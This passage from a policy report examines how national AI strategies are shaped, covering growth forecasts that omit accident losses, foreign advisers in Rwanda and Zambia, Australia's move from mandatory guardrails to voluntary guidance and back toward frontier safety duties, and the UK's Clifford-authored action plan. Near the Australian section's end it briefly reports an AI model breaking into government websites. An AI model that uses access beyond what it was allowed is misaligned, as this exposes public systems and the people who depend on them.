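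EY's *The economic upside of AI for Australia* forecasts a rise of 2.0 to 2.4 percent by 2036. The range is narrow because EY's low and high cases vary AI's assumed effect on productivity by only 10 percent either way, whereas published estimates of that effect differ more than tenfold.

The lowest estimates are probably too low now, because they depend on 2022 computing prices and on experiments with early chatbots. The Commission notes that measured gains have grown as models have improved. Still, a government that quotes one of these estimates without its assumptions is choosing a rate of AI adoption without disclosing it.

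### The losses that forecasters leave out

The calculation includes only benefits. To include harm, a forecaster would have to multiply the probability of each kind of accident or misuse by the damage it would do, add up the results, and subtract this total expected loss. For example, a hypothetical 2 percent chance each year of an AI-assisted cyberattack costing A$500 billion would be an expected loss of A$10 billion a year.

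Microsoft and the Tech Council mention biased outputs, privacy and misuse but do not lower their forecast to account for them. They make one adjustment for workers, assuming that 7 percent of the hours AI frees up would not go into other work. They count those hours as adding nothing, although a worker who loses a job is worse off.

The Productivity Commission lists several reasons why its estimate might be too high or too low, including weak competition, slow uptake, and free products that GDP does not measure, but it does not list accidents or misuse. Going by the Commission's descriptions, none of the seven other studies it compares includes losses from accidents or misuse in its method either, and no finance ministry seems to have published an AI growth forecast that does.

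Economists have ways to analyze AI's harms as well as its benefits. Acemoglu's paper discusses new tasks with negative social value, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, though his 0.53 percent estimate excludes them. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, also from 2024, Charles Jones of Stanford University weighs faster growth against a chance of human extinction. He finds that the acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

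Leaving losses out of a forecast has the same effect as assuming they are zero, which is surely wrong. The usual defence is that nobody knows the probabilities, which is true, but the adoption rates are guesses too, and forecasters publish those. A rough range for losses would be more honest than leaving them out. GDP also counts money spent on repairs and extra security as output, so a destructive attack could partly show up as growth.

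Leaving accidents out of the forecasts affects which goals look sensible. If a model's economic gains grow with adoption and it includes no losses from accidents, any safety rule that slows adoption appears only to cost money. The only remaining economic argument for such a rule is that people are more likely to adopt AI if they trust it. Microsoft, the Tech Council and the Canadian government all make this argument. It works well for visible protections such as privacy, but gives much less support to rules against rare disasters that most customers never think about.

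These models also give little information about who gets the money. MEAA, Australia's media union, objected in its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) to the Commission treating productivity as the main driver of wages. It called the assumption that gains reach workers automatically "increasingly tenuous".

### Who holds the pen

Consultancies and advisory institutes supply forecasts and also help to write the strategies. The government, a foreign aid agency or the adviser's own donors may fund this help. The ministry normally remains the official author.

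Some advisers publish templates that any government can use. The World Economic Forum's *Blueprint for Intelligent Economies* (2025), produced with the consulting and accounting firm KPMG, sets out nine "strategic objectives" for national AI programmes, each with five capabilities to build. One of the nine is guardrails for ethics, safety and security. Most of the others are about building AI, paying for it or using more of it, though the Forum says guardrails are among the three objectives countries most often prioritise. An official short of time could copy the whole list. The Forum and KPMG would then be the agenda origin of a strategy they had never worked on.

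Several outside organisations contributed to Rwanda's national AI policy. According to a session description for the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2020 Pre-Event 27 AI Commons for Humanity*, the ICT ministry and the utilities regulator engaged The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, in 2020 and 2021. FAIR Forward, an AI programme of the German development agency GIZ, handled the implementation. Digital Watch's *The National AI Policy of Rwanda* names the ministry and regulator as the policy's developers, supported by these two organisations and a Rwandan centre in the World Economic Forum's network. The Forum describes the centre as a key contributor that brought in "international insights".

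It is fairly clear who took part in the Rwandan case, but much harder to find out who proposed which goal. Earlier national plans show that Rwanda wanted to become an African innovation hub before it hired any advisers, and they may mostly have helped it pursue that goal. The advisers may also have added the ethical guidelines, but only the successive drafts could settle that. A comparison from University College Dublin describes a broader process in Ghana, where the communications ministry held workshops with start-ups, academics, telecoms companies and public bodies.

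Zambia launched its strategy in November 2024. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies*, the technology ministry led the work, with technical assistance from the Tony Blair Institute and contributions from Finland and a programme of the American aid agency USAID. CoinGeek's *Zambia working with EU on AI strategy* reports the minister, Felix Mutati, as saying that the government had partnered with the institute to formulate the strategy. "Formulate" suggests that the institute helped choose what went into the strategy, whereas "technical assistance" could mean checking a draft.

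### The Tony Blair Institute

The Tony Blair Institute, a non-profit founded by the former British prime minister, publishes policy papers and also places advisers inside governments. It can therefore recommend a policy in public and then help a ministry adopt and carry it out. Its paper *How a Pan-African Roadmap Can Unlock the Potential of AI* says the institute is advising Senegal on AI and data policy and helped the country become the first African member of the Global Partnership for AI, an intergovernmental group. In Zambia, the institute stayed on after the strategy was finished. In November 2025, it signed an agreement with the United Nations Development Programme to support the Zambian government jointly on digital projects (UNDP, 2025).

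Governments pay for some of the institute's work, and donors pay for much of the rest. Its largest donor is Larry Ellison, co-founder of the American software company Oracle. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found in 2025 that Ellison's foundation had given or pledged well over $300 million since 2021. The institute says that donors don't control its policy work.

The Tony Blair Institute's main donor made his fortune from Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, including to governments. The institute's *Building Foundations* argues that AI in Malawi's public services needs large amounts of data and strong digital systems, and presents the institute as the organisation to help. The advice is reasonable, since AI does need data, but following it would also enlarge Oracle's market. A government can only weigh this conflict of interest if it knows about it, so the strategy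 should disclose the funding next to the institute's name.

Advisers' outlook may matter more than money. The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* advises leaders of poorer countries to strengthen capacity at the centre of government, reform procurement and attract private finance. OpenAI's Australian plan also recommends a central AI unit and new procurement rules. Such similarities could arise without coordination, because people who have worked in technology companies, consultancies and reforming governments tend to share a view of what a modern state should do. A ministry that hires any of them is likely to get advice based on that view.

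Many governments would probably have chosen growth as a goal without advisers of this kind, so the advisers' influence may not explain why national goals are so alike. ECDPM, a European think tank on development policy, names several of the same outside bodies as active across Africa, including the World Economic Forum, The Future Society and GIZ. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African AI strategies, finds that governments treat AI first as a development opportunity, with risk generally second. Yilma and Wodajo, in *Strategy as Governance*, also see considerable emphasis on opportunities. But the 2026 study attributes this pattern to a desire to catch up with richer countries, and points out that optimism about AI isn't peculiar to Africa.

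### When a ministry has no staff

Some governments have only a few officials who understand AI, and those officials have other work. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025), a review of 20 countries, found Namibia, Botswana and Zimbabwe still at the drafting stage, with discussions scattered across ministries. Progress at that stage often depends on partnerships with donors. The reviewers praised Zambia for making meaningful progress with a smaller economy. Zambia's reliance on outside help evidently didn't prevent this progress, though one country's example can't show that the help caused it.

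Turning advisers away could also leave a ministry more dependent on companies. Officials still have to decide how much computing power the country needs or what to ask of a cloud provider, and without independent advice they will rely on the provider's. An aid agency or institute has interests too, but it has usually seen how several other countries handled the same problem.

Critics think the help often goes too far. *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024), a survey of the field, says that some strategies are "dictated from outside" the continent and that organisers hold meetings in hotels that local people could never afford. Rwanda and Zambia don't obviously fit that description, because a ministry led the work in both countries, though it could still have accepted most of what its advisers wrote.

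GIZ (2025) instead supported about 20 government officials from six countries, including Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda, who compared their experience and worked on an AI policy playbook together. This is slower than hiring a team to deliver a document, and officials who learn from one another can still share the same blind spots. But the people who worked through the choices are still in government when the strategy needs revising. A ministry that must hire outside drafters could get some of the same benefit by writing down its objectives before they arrive, then publishing the contract, the funders' names and the first draft alongside the finished strategy.

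## Australia: from mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan

Australia had draft AI rules before OpenAI sent it a blueprint. In September 2024 Ed Husic, then the minister for industry and science, proposed the ten mandatory guardrails. Fifteen months later the government published a national AI strategy without them, and eleven months after that it promised binding rules of a different kind. AI companies, economists, unions and the Trump administration all had an interest in the result, and the order of events helps to show who influenced each decision.

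### Ten guardrails and a pause

Husic, a former union leader, began in 2023 with a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. The Labor government favoured caution at the time. Under its predecessor, an automated scheme known as robodebt had wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, and Labor wanted to avoid comparisons, according to Middleton (2026) in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*.

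The 2024 proposals paper defined high-risk AI, set out the ten guardrails and gave three options for making them law, according to AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, a notice for manufacturers. The guardrails were mostly procedural. An organisation that built or used high-risk AI would have to make someone accountable for it, manage its risks, check the quality and origin of its data, test it before and after release, and make sure people could step in. It would also have to tell people when they were dealing with AI, give them a way to challenge the outcome, share information with other firms in the supply chain, keep records, and prove it complied.

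The three legal options were to amend existing laws one area at a time, to pass a framework law and adapt existing laws to it, or to write a single AI Act. Husic planned an Act, and a Senate committee recommended one in November 2024. Any of the three could have reached steps 4 and 5 of the strength scale, because the guardrails covered both users and developers. Husic presented the guardrails as something businesses also wanted, since companies had asked for "greater clarity around using AI safely".

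In January 2025 Husic said that the government's work on the guardrails was in "the final stages". The work then stopped while he was still the minister. Riley, in *Husic’s AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump*, reported that the government had paused the guardrails because the new American administration was heading in the opposite direction. Middleton says instead that the government put off the decision because an election was approaching. Meanwhile, a commentary from early 2025, *Government exposed by lack of action on AI*, accused Husic of ignoring calls from industry and researchers for more investment.

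After Labor won the election in May 2025, Husic lost his post in a deal between the party's factions. AI policy doesn't seem to have been the reason. Riley reports in *Ed Husic* that, in his first major interview afterwards, Husic complained of the "timidity" of the government's first term and said that Labor needed a growth agenda, so the minister behind the guardrails did not oppose growth.

His job went to Tim Ayres, a senator close to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. Andrew Charlton, an economist with a background in business and technology, became assistant minister with responsibility for AI. Middleton reports that some colleagues took Charlton's appointment as a sign that the government would be more open to what American technology companies wanted. Charlton told her that safety and opportunity depend on each other, and that the government could not succeed in only one.

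### From the roundtable to the plan

In its August 2025 interim report, the Productivity Commission advised the government to pause the guardrails until it had reviewed existing law for gaps, because it considered AI-specific rules a last resort. Under this approach, a government would identify a harm, check whether existing law dealt with it, amend that law if it fell short, and write a new one only if amendment could not work.

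The government's economic roundtable met on 19 August, eight days after Charlton left to meet AI companies in Seattle and San Francisco. Stephen Kennedy, who heads the prime minister's department, told participants that the public service had tried to stop its staff using personal AI accounts for work, "and we can't." Officials had let staff use commercial tools as long as they entered nothing classified or identifying. Some participants were alarmed about data security, while others were surprised at how far the government lagged behind private firms.

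In late October, as iTnews reported, the government ruled out a copyright exemption for AI training. In November it announced an AI safety institute. On 2 December it published the National AI Plan and dropped the mandatory guardrails.

The plan has nine actions under its three goals. Three of the actions closely match the areas that officials were already considering in June. For safety, the Australian Government relies on "largely technology-neutral" laws that regulators already enforce, and asks those regulators to report any gaps. The closest thing to the mandatory guardrails is voluntary guidance for businesses, built around six "essential practices". Replacing the guardrails with this guidance is a drop from step 5 to step 2 on the strength scale, although some existing laws, such as the online safety codes, are binding.

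Two weeks later, in answer to questions from senators, the industry department confirmed that it would not set up a permanent AI advisory body. This body was also part of the earlier agenda, and the government had proposed and funded it in its 2024 budget. ABC's *Federal Government Abandons Plans to Establish a Permanent Artificial Intelligence Advisory Body* (2025) covers the decision. A temporary expert group had already been advising the government. A critical article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) lists that group and the guardrails among several initiatives that "went nowhere". Without a permanent body, ministers lost a regular source of policy options from people who weren't selling AI.

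### What OpenAI got

Most of OpenAI's ten points from July 2025 appear in the plan in some form. The last row of the table covers OpenAI's separate request on copyright.

| OpenAI's request | What the National AI Plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National AI skills training | Courses through the vocational training system; postgraduate scholarships | Taken up |
| 2. Tax incentives for businesses that adopt AI | Advice for small firms and an existing tax incentive for research, but none for adoption | Absent |
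| 3. AI literacy in schools and universities | School trials of generative AI; a promise to "explore ways" to equip learners | Partly taken up |
| 4. Modernised government services | A shared AI platform for agencies, GovAI, and a separate plan for the public service | Taken up |
| 5. Access to government data | A promise to explore opening more datasets, perhaps including economic statistics | Partly taken up |
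| 6. A trained public service and a central AI unit | Training for every public servant, a chief AI officer in every agency, central hosting through GovAI | Taken up |
| 7. Reformed procurement rules | A promise to address long-term contracts as a barrier, but no new purchasing rules | Partly taken up |
| 8. Investment in data centres and computing power | Help for private investors with approvals, but no federal backstops | Partly taken up |
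| 9. Affordable renewable energy for them | Planned principles under which data centres would help bring new renewable supply online | Partly taken up |
| 10. A regional hub for standards and investment | The aim of making Australia "an AI hub for the region" | Taken up |
| Copyright law that speeds up AI development | An exception for text and data mining ruled out | Refused |

Many of the matching policies are older than OpenAI's blueprint, so nine matches out of ten is weaker evidence of OpenAI's influence than it seems. In many rows, OpenAI was asking ministers to do more of what they were already doing. The framework for AI in schools and the government's data strategy date from 2023. OpenAI asked the government to use a "single front door" for investors and described this as an existing commitment. The A$460 million that the government advertises for AI is also "existing funding already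 available or committed".

OpenAI was least successful when it asked for something new and expensive. It got no tax break for adoption, no federal guarantee for data centres and no change to copyright. This suggests that the blueprint did more to support the government's direction than to set it, though such support may well sway an undecided minister.

The government ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would let developers copy protected works to train models without asking the owners, but kept consulting on other changes to copyright law. The companies kept asking for changes. In June 2026 Scott Farquhar, who chairs the Tech Council, said that to train a model in Australia he would have to reach a deal with every recording artist in the world. Ayres replied that the government was not budging on artists' rights.

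### What the government added

Several parts of the plan have no counterpart in OpenAI's ten points. The two largest are an AI safety institute and protections for workers. Others include commitments on Indigenous control of data, possible restrictions on apps that create fake nude images, and clearer consumer law.

The government pledged A$29.9 million for the institute, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. That is about a fifteenth of the A$460 million in existing AI funding. The institute will study "upstream" risks from how developers build and train models, and "downstream" harms to people from the models' use. It will also test models, advise ministers and regulators, and work with similar institutes abroad. Ayres (2025) also promised published research when he announced the institute.

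The institute belongs at step 3 of the strength scale because it can advise a regulator that a company is breaking the law, but it relies on the regulator to act. There is little public record of its work so far. By June 2026 Ayres was saying that the government had "delivered" it, and a government release in July referred to its "recent establishment", but neither statement mentioned a model it had tested or a finding it had published.

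The passages on workers are longer but weaker. Under the plan, employers who introduce AI should consult their staff, protect their privacy, and tell them how algorithmic tools measure their performance. The union for shop workers reports that a supermarket employee with thirty years' experience received a written warning for inaccurate scanning, based on alerts from an AI monitoring system. Nobody told the employee what error rate was acceptable or how the alerts had been checked. Under the plan, the employer should have explained this, but that is only a principle, at step 1. The only firmer commitment is a review of whether workplace law deals adequately with AI.

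### Why the guardrails disappeared

The guardrails are a convincing example of Bachrach and Baratz's nondecision, because the government had openly considered them before leaving them out of the National AI Plan. In the plan, ministers argued for relying on existing law without explaining what was wrong with Husic's proposal. There are at least five explanations.

Husic blames fear of Donald Trump. "We blinked in the face of Donald Trump," he told the television programme Four Corners (ABC News, 2026). He said that Australia was already taking "heat" from Trump and Elon Musk over its social media laws, and that the government decided to "duck that fight". Husic lost both his job and his policy, so he has reasons to tell the story this way. But Riley had reported the same cause while Husic was still in office, so Husic probably didn't invent it later. The government was also negotiating with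 Washington. By December 2025 the two countries had agreed to develop a "Technology Prosperity Deal" covering AI, and a new AI Act could have complicated it.

Ayres denies that the Trump administration influenced the move away from mandatory guardrails. He cites the ban on social media accounts for under-16s as evidence that the government will regulate large technology companies when it needs to. Husic argues from the same law that the government did not want a second fight with Washington. The Australian parliament passed the ban in November 2024, before Trump returned to office, so it is weak evidence of the government's willingness to start a new fight. But the government kept the ban despite American pressure, which suggests that fear alone does not explain the move.

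Ayres himself says that existing law works better. He doubts that an Act written in 2026 would still be adequate in 2027, let alone 2030. His argument has some merit. A medical device regulator knows far more about AI in hospitals than a new AI agency would, and the government's review of consumer law found that customers have the same protections for AI products as for any others. Tony Sheldon, the Labor senator whose committee had recommended a single Act, has since changed his mind. The government also says that an Act would take too long and might leave gaps in existing laws.

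But the argument depends on the existing laws being good. In the plan the government praises Australia's "robust privacy protections" while promising to modernise the Privacy Act. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, calls that law "dangerously out of date" and says it was largely drafted before the internet. Ayres's worry about speed also applies less to the guardrails than to detailed technical rules, because a duty to test a system and keep records does not become outdated when a better model comes out.

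The Productivity Commission's economic advice is another possible reason for the move away from mandatory guardrails. The plan follows that advice closely, with existing regulators looking for gaps and no new general law. But the Commission can't have caused the original pause, because its report came out months later. It may have helped to make a temporary pause permanent by giving ministers a respectable reason that had nothing to do with Washington. Albanese has since described the Commission as generally presenting "the economic rationalist view of the world", which suggests that he doesn't fully share that view.

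The timing is also evidence against OpenAI's blueprint as the cause, because the pause came before the company and the department discussed the blueprint in May 2025. The wider industry could still have influenced the decision. Middleton writes that AI companies had been asking Australian governments for concessions on land, law, energy and water since at least early 2025, and private conversations about the guardrails could easily have begun earlier. But the companies could not get everything they wanted, as copyright shows.

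One reason for the difference may be who stood to lose. Songwriters, journalists and publishers know when a change in copyright threatens them, and they have unions and royalty societies to defend them. People whom a faulty hiring system might reject in three years' time don't yet know they could be affected. An industry can easily defeat a rule that protects them, or ministers may drop it unprompted. The second case would not meet Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture, but it could leave the public just as exposed.

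Union influence helps explain the plan's passages on workers, but not the disappearance of the guardrails, because the unions wanted more regulation. The employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, held regular informal meetings with unions and business for months before the plan came out, and the government turned them into a formal forum in April 2026. Sheldon, a former union leader, also pushed within the party for worker protections. Although Labor governments depend on unions in a way they don't depend on OpenAI, the unions got mostly promises of consultation.

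The most likely account combines several of these. The election and the Trump administration stopped the guardrails, Husic's removal left them without an advocate in cabinet, and the Commission gave his successors a reason not to revive them. Industry probably helped shape the policy that replaced them. Cabinet papers could overturn this account, particularly if they showed that ministers had lost faith in the guardrails before Trump took office.

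### Binding rules return in 2026

The government's first new limits applied to data centres, which use large amounts of power and water. ABC News, citing anonymous industry sources, reported that Anthropic wanted 5 gigawatts of new computing capacity in Australia by 2030 and 20 gigawatts in the longer term. Anthropic would not comment on the figures. Alan Finkel, a former chief scientist, estimated that 20 gigawatts would require Australia to increase its electricity generation by about 60 percent. In a poll by DemosAU, only 23 percent of Australians said they would be happy to have a data centre built nearby.

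In March 2026 the government issued a set of expectations for data centres, which Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* (2026) treats as a forerunner of what came next. On 15 July Albanese announced at the University of Sydney that he would put national standards into law. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, set out four obligations for large data centres:

- underwrite their own new power supply
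- pay the full cost of connecting to the grid
- cut their power use when the grid needs it
- use water as efficiently as possible

The standards nearly reverse the bargain that OpenAI proposed a year earlier. The company wanted the government to guarantee demand for data centres and help pay for the energy system around them. Under the standards, operators would carry much of that cost in return for faster approvals. The government still wants the investment, but the standards limit how companies may pursue it.

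Albanese also moved control of AI policy to his own department, where a new Office of AI is to draft the standards, according to ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The article also quotes his warning against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". UTS describes the office more cynically as "a single door for lobbyists". A central office can make departments work together, but it also gives a company one place to press its case.

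Ministers then published a list of consumer safety priorities. The Attorney-General's Department describes a "digital duty of care", which would require AI companies to build in safety from the start, as well as further privacy reform and work on AI in the workplace. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* judged that the government had reversed course from voluntary standards to mandatory ones. For AI safety, that judgement was a little premature, because the most definite of the July obligations covered electricity and water, and a data centre could meet all of them while running a dangerous model.

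The larger change on safety came after OpenAI's June breach of government websites, including a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University quoted in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), said the news took roughly three months to reach the government and then arrived in a generic inbox. The government ordered a rapid review in September.

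On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced mandatory safeguards, with a regulator to enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls during development and deployment, and report incidents quickly to the government. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds risk assessments and regular disclosure of each company's safety framework. If parliament passes these duties, they will reach step 5 of the strength scale.

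There is no bill yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) noted on the day of the announcement that the government had given no date for one. By 21 November, a bill was expected in early 2027, according to Mills' *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (2026). The government also hopes to legislate the data centre standards then.

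Husic's guardrails applied to any organisation that built or used AI in a high-risk setting, whereas the new duties would apply only to a handful of developers. A bank that used a biased system to refuse loans would have come under the first scheme but probably not the second. The new duties are better suited to the breach that prompted them, though Arora thinks they cover only half of that problem, because the government would learn of a breach after it had happened. He would also make companies document what each AI agent may do without supervision, and require an agent to stop when a system refuses it access. His colleague Geoff Webb wants the law to make clear that developers and users are legally responsible for what their systems do.

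The November announcement also bears on the dispute between Husic and Ayres. Trump was still president, so his opposition cannot have been an absolute bar to Australian rules. But circumstances had changed since early 2025. American restrictions in June had temporarily cut Australia off from Anthropic's most powerful models, which weakened the case for deferring to Washington, and an AI model had now broken into an Australian government website. Ministers may have been more willing to risk a quarrel with Washington after a real harm than they were when the harm was hypothetical.

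### How long an early agenda lasts

The guardrails were the government's working policy for less than eight months, from September 2024 until the pause. The reliance on existing law that replaced them lasted eleven months, from the National AI Plan to the November announcement. Neither position lasted a year, despite Husic's detailed preparation and the Productivity Commission's authority.

The broad goals have lasted much better. When Albanese announced the data centre standards, he described them as a way to "capture the opportunity, share the benefits and keep Australians safe", almost exactly the wording of the December plan. Goals this general survive partly because they rule out so little. The government has used the same three headings both when it decided not to write new AI laws and when it decided to write several. OpenAI, or anyone else trying to shape a strategy early, therefore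 gains less than it seems from getting a favoured objective into the headings, because the government can still change who pays and who must obey.

A statute is harder to drop than a proposal. Husic's guardrails went through more than a year of consultation and drafting without becoming a bill, so an election, a change of minister and an advisory report were enough to end them. The frontier safety duties were at the same stage in early December 2026. The prime minister backed them, but no text was before parliament.

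## The United Kingdom: a plan written by one appointed adviser

On 26 July 2024, three weeks after Labour won the general election, the science and technology secretary, Peter Kyle, appointed Matt Clifford to write the British government's AI strategy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneurs First, a firm that invests in new technology companies, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research with public money. Before Clifford had written the plan, Kyle also announced a new unit to carry out its recommendations, according to techUK's *Putting AI at the heart of Government’s agenda* (2024).

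### The commission

Kyle's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave Clifford the plan's main goals in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: terms of reference* (2024). It asked him for a roadmap to "capture the opportunities of AI to enhance growth and productivity", and to consider how the UK could build a globally competitive AI sector, raise productivity by adopting AI, use AI in government, and improve the data, infrastructure and procurement that adoption depends on. The terms of reference don't mention safety, and they treat regulatory reform only as a way to help adoption.

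The department promised research and interviews with experts from industry, academia, government, regulators and civil society, but not a public consultation. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) doesn't list the people Clifford interviewed, but its footnotes show some of its sources. They cite "Business leader interviews, August 2024" for the claims that AI assistants free up to 20 percent of an employee's time and that AI cuts the time professional firms spend producing documents by 20 to 80 percent. Other footnotes cite government data, academic research, a manifesto from a start-up lobby group and, on hiring AI specialists, the Tony Blair Institute. No footnote cites a trade union, a consumer group or a survey of the public.

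The plan's largest figure, £400 billion in extra economic output by 2030, comes from *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report by the consultancy Public First. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee derived the same total from OECD estimates, but only as an upper limit reached after ten years.

Clifford was formally the lead reviewer for six weeks, from 22 July to 3 September 2024. Someone was still checking sources for the footnotes on 3 December, so the DSIT officials who supported him throughout probably did much of the work to finish the plan.

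### Three goals and their numbers

The plan came out on 13 January 2025 with 50 recommendations under three goals.

| Goal | Main recommendations | Numerical targets |
|---|---|---|
| Lay the foundations | Public supercomputers; "AI Growth Zones" where data centres get power and planning approval faster; public data; skills | At least 20 times more public AI computing capacity by 2030; at least five public datasets opened; tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030 |
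| Adopt AI across the economy | Quick trials in public services, then national use of what works; AI "champions" in key industries | Pay for AI specialists in government of at least 75 percent of the private-sector rate; no target for adoption by businesses |
| Build home-grown AI firms | A new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to invest in companies and form partnerships with them | None |

The computing target is the most precise and the easiest to check, but it is less ambitious than it sounds. Clifford assumed that the computing power AI requires would keep growing fourfold every year. At that rate, 20 times more capacity covers a little over two years of growth, while five years would require about 1,000 times more. He argued that the target would be cheap to meet because each pound spent on chips should buy eight times as much computing by 2030. On that assumption, the larger system's chips would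 cost about two and a half times what the original ones did. The target may well be good value for university researchers, but it can't keep Britain level with the leading companies.

Clifford wanted the country to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He called this an "asymmetric bet". He argued that if AI progress slows, Britain still benefits from today's systems, and if it continues, a country with no stake in advanced AI will have no say over it. This argument compares investing too much with investing too little, but it leaves out accidents and misuse, as did the growth forecasts that Australia relied on. Clifford presented safety as another reason to have national champions, which he said would give Britain influence over the "values, safety and governance" of future AI.

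Several of these recommendations, including faster approvals for data centres, access to public data and easier procurement, resemble what OpenAI asked of Australia six months later. As with the Tony Blair Institute's advice, a shared outlook could explain the resemblance.

### What Clifford recommended on safety

Clifford went further on safety than his terms of reference required. He recommended that the government expand the AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, and invest in tools for checking that AI systems work as claimed. Both recommendations belong around step 3 of the strength scale. He also urged ministers to clarify quickly how they would regulate frontier models, but he didn't propose any particular duty on developers. His main condition was that regulation should preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that the institute had built up.

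Clifford's advice on other regulators was mostly about growth. He wanted ministers to pay for more AI expertise and tell regulators to enable "safe AI innovation". He also wanted every regulator to report each year on how it had helped AI-driven innovation and growth, with figures such as how long it took to make licensing decisions, but he didn't ask them to report on harm they had prevented. If regulators still lacked the incentive to promote innovation, he suggested considering a central body with a "higher risk tolerance", which would start small. It could license trials of AI products, override the rules of a particular sector and take on the liability, so the public rather than the company might pay for a failed trial.

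Clifford wrote that the government must protect citizens from the most significant risks "without blocking the path towards AI's transformative potential". That makes safety an objective to balance against growth rather than a limit on it.

### What the government accepted

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, endorsed the plan on the day it came out. News reports, including *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI* (Nugent, 2025), said the government would take forward all 50 measures. In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), however, the department agreed with 47 recommendations and partially agreed with two, on a dataset of British media and on visas for graduates of leading AI universities. On copyright, where Clifford wanted rules at least as competitive as the EU's, it said only that it had launched a consultation.

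Some of the 47 agreements were weaker than the recommendations. Clifford wanted the government to require all regulators to report on innovation, for example, but DSIT agreed only to request reports from those with significant AI activities. On frontier models, DSIT promised more than he had asked for, saying it would consult on legislation and intended to give the institute a basis in law.

Bachrach and Baratz's warning about presidents whose every bill passes applies here. Clifford worked from the ministers' brief with their officials, so the ministers were unlikely to reject much of his plan. His influence probably lay in details the brief didn't contain, such as the growth zones and the sovereign AI unit.

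### An investor as author

Clifford had money in the industry he was advising on. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists direct stakes in about 40 companies, including Helsing, which makes military AI, and the San Francisco Compute Company, which sells computing power. It also lists six private funds. In *Revealed*, the newsletter Democracy for Sale reported that he had interests in almost 500 technology firms. That figure probably includes companies backed by Entrepreneurs First, whose investments DSIT did not publish. In *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment fund*, the newsletter said it understood that the department considered those investments commercially sensitive.

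The terms of reference said only that officials would work with Clifford to identify and address conflicts of interest. DSIT first published his interests on 10 October 2024, five weeks after his role as reviewer ended, so outsiders couldn't compare them with his work while he was doing it.

Clifford's next post came with stricter published conditions. On the day the plan came out, Starmer made him AI Opportunities Adviser, an unpaid role that included helping to deliver the plan, according to a DSIT press release (2025). Clifford agreed to make no new investments in AI companies, to stay out of decisions on investment and public procurement, and to try to sell his shares in Faculty, a British AI company, without profiting from any rise in their value after he signed. He had sold them by late February.

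He also had to leave any discussion of something he had a financial interest in. That rule works for a contract with a company the adviser part-owns, but it works badly for a national AI strategy, which affects almost every company in the field. Clifford recommended direct public investment in start-ups, easier visas for their founders, and payment for start-ups that bid for government work. These may be good policies, but an investor in start-ups would probably favour them.

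One industry source told Democracy for Sale that the government was right to involve entrepreneurs but wrong to let "one man" write the policy and then accept everything he proposed. Some other critics thought he worried too much about existential dangers and too little about bias, copyright or economic benefits, according to IT Pro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*. Creative workers complained that he favoured technology companies because he wanted to let them train AI on copyrighted material. A committee might have had the same faults, but its members could have challenged each other's assumptions.

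The case for Clifford is that he knew the subject, the government announced his appointment openly, and ministers made the decisions. Even Democracy for Sale describes him as a widely respected expert. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark said he had declared his interests and agreed safeguards with the department's top official. She also said the government had "directly appointed" him as adviser, so the process was public but not competitive. Ministers had only one finished list of options when they made their decisions.

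Clifford left the adviser's post in July 2025. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America, as The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, and the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a "clear conflict of interest". He then resigned but agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. He took the job two years after the review, so it is weak evidence of his motives in 2024. But the UK plan's main author now deals with governments on behalf of an AI developer, and the published conditions on his adviser post did not prevent this.

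### The same adviser with a different brief

Clifford had earlier worked on AI safety for a Conservative government. From August to November 2023 he was the prime minister's representative to the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park. He then joined the advisory board of the new AI Safety Institute, which he was "instrumental in establishing", according to TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025).

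Rishi Sunak's government asked Clifford to help with a safety summit, and a year later Kyle asked him for a growth plan. Both got what they asked for, which suggests that the request shaped the result more than the choice of adviser did. The comparison is rough, because the technology and the economy had changed, and Clifford's views may have changed too. Clifford also seems to have had some influence of his own. Kyle's brief didn't require him to recommend expanding the institute, and an investor who hadn't helped set it up might not have done so.

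### A law that hasn't arrived

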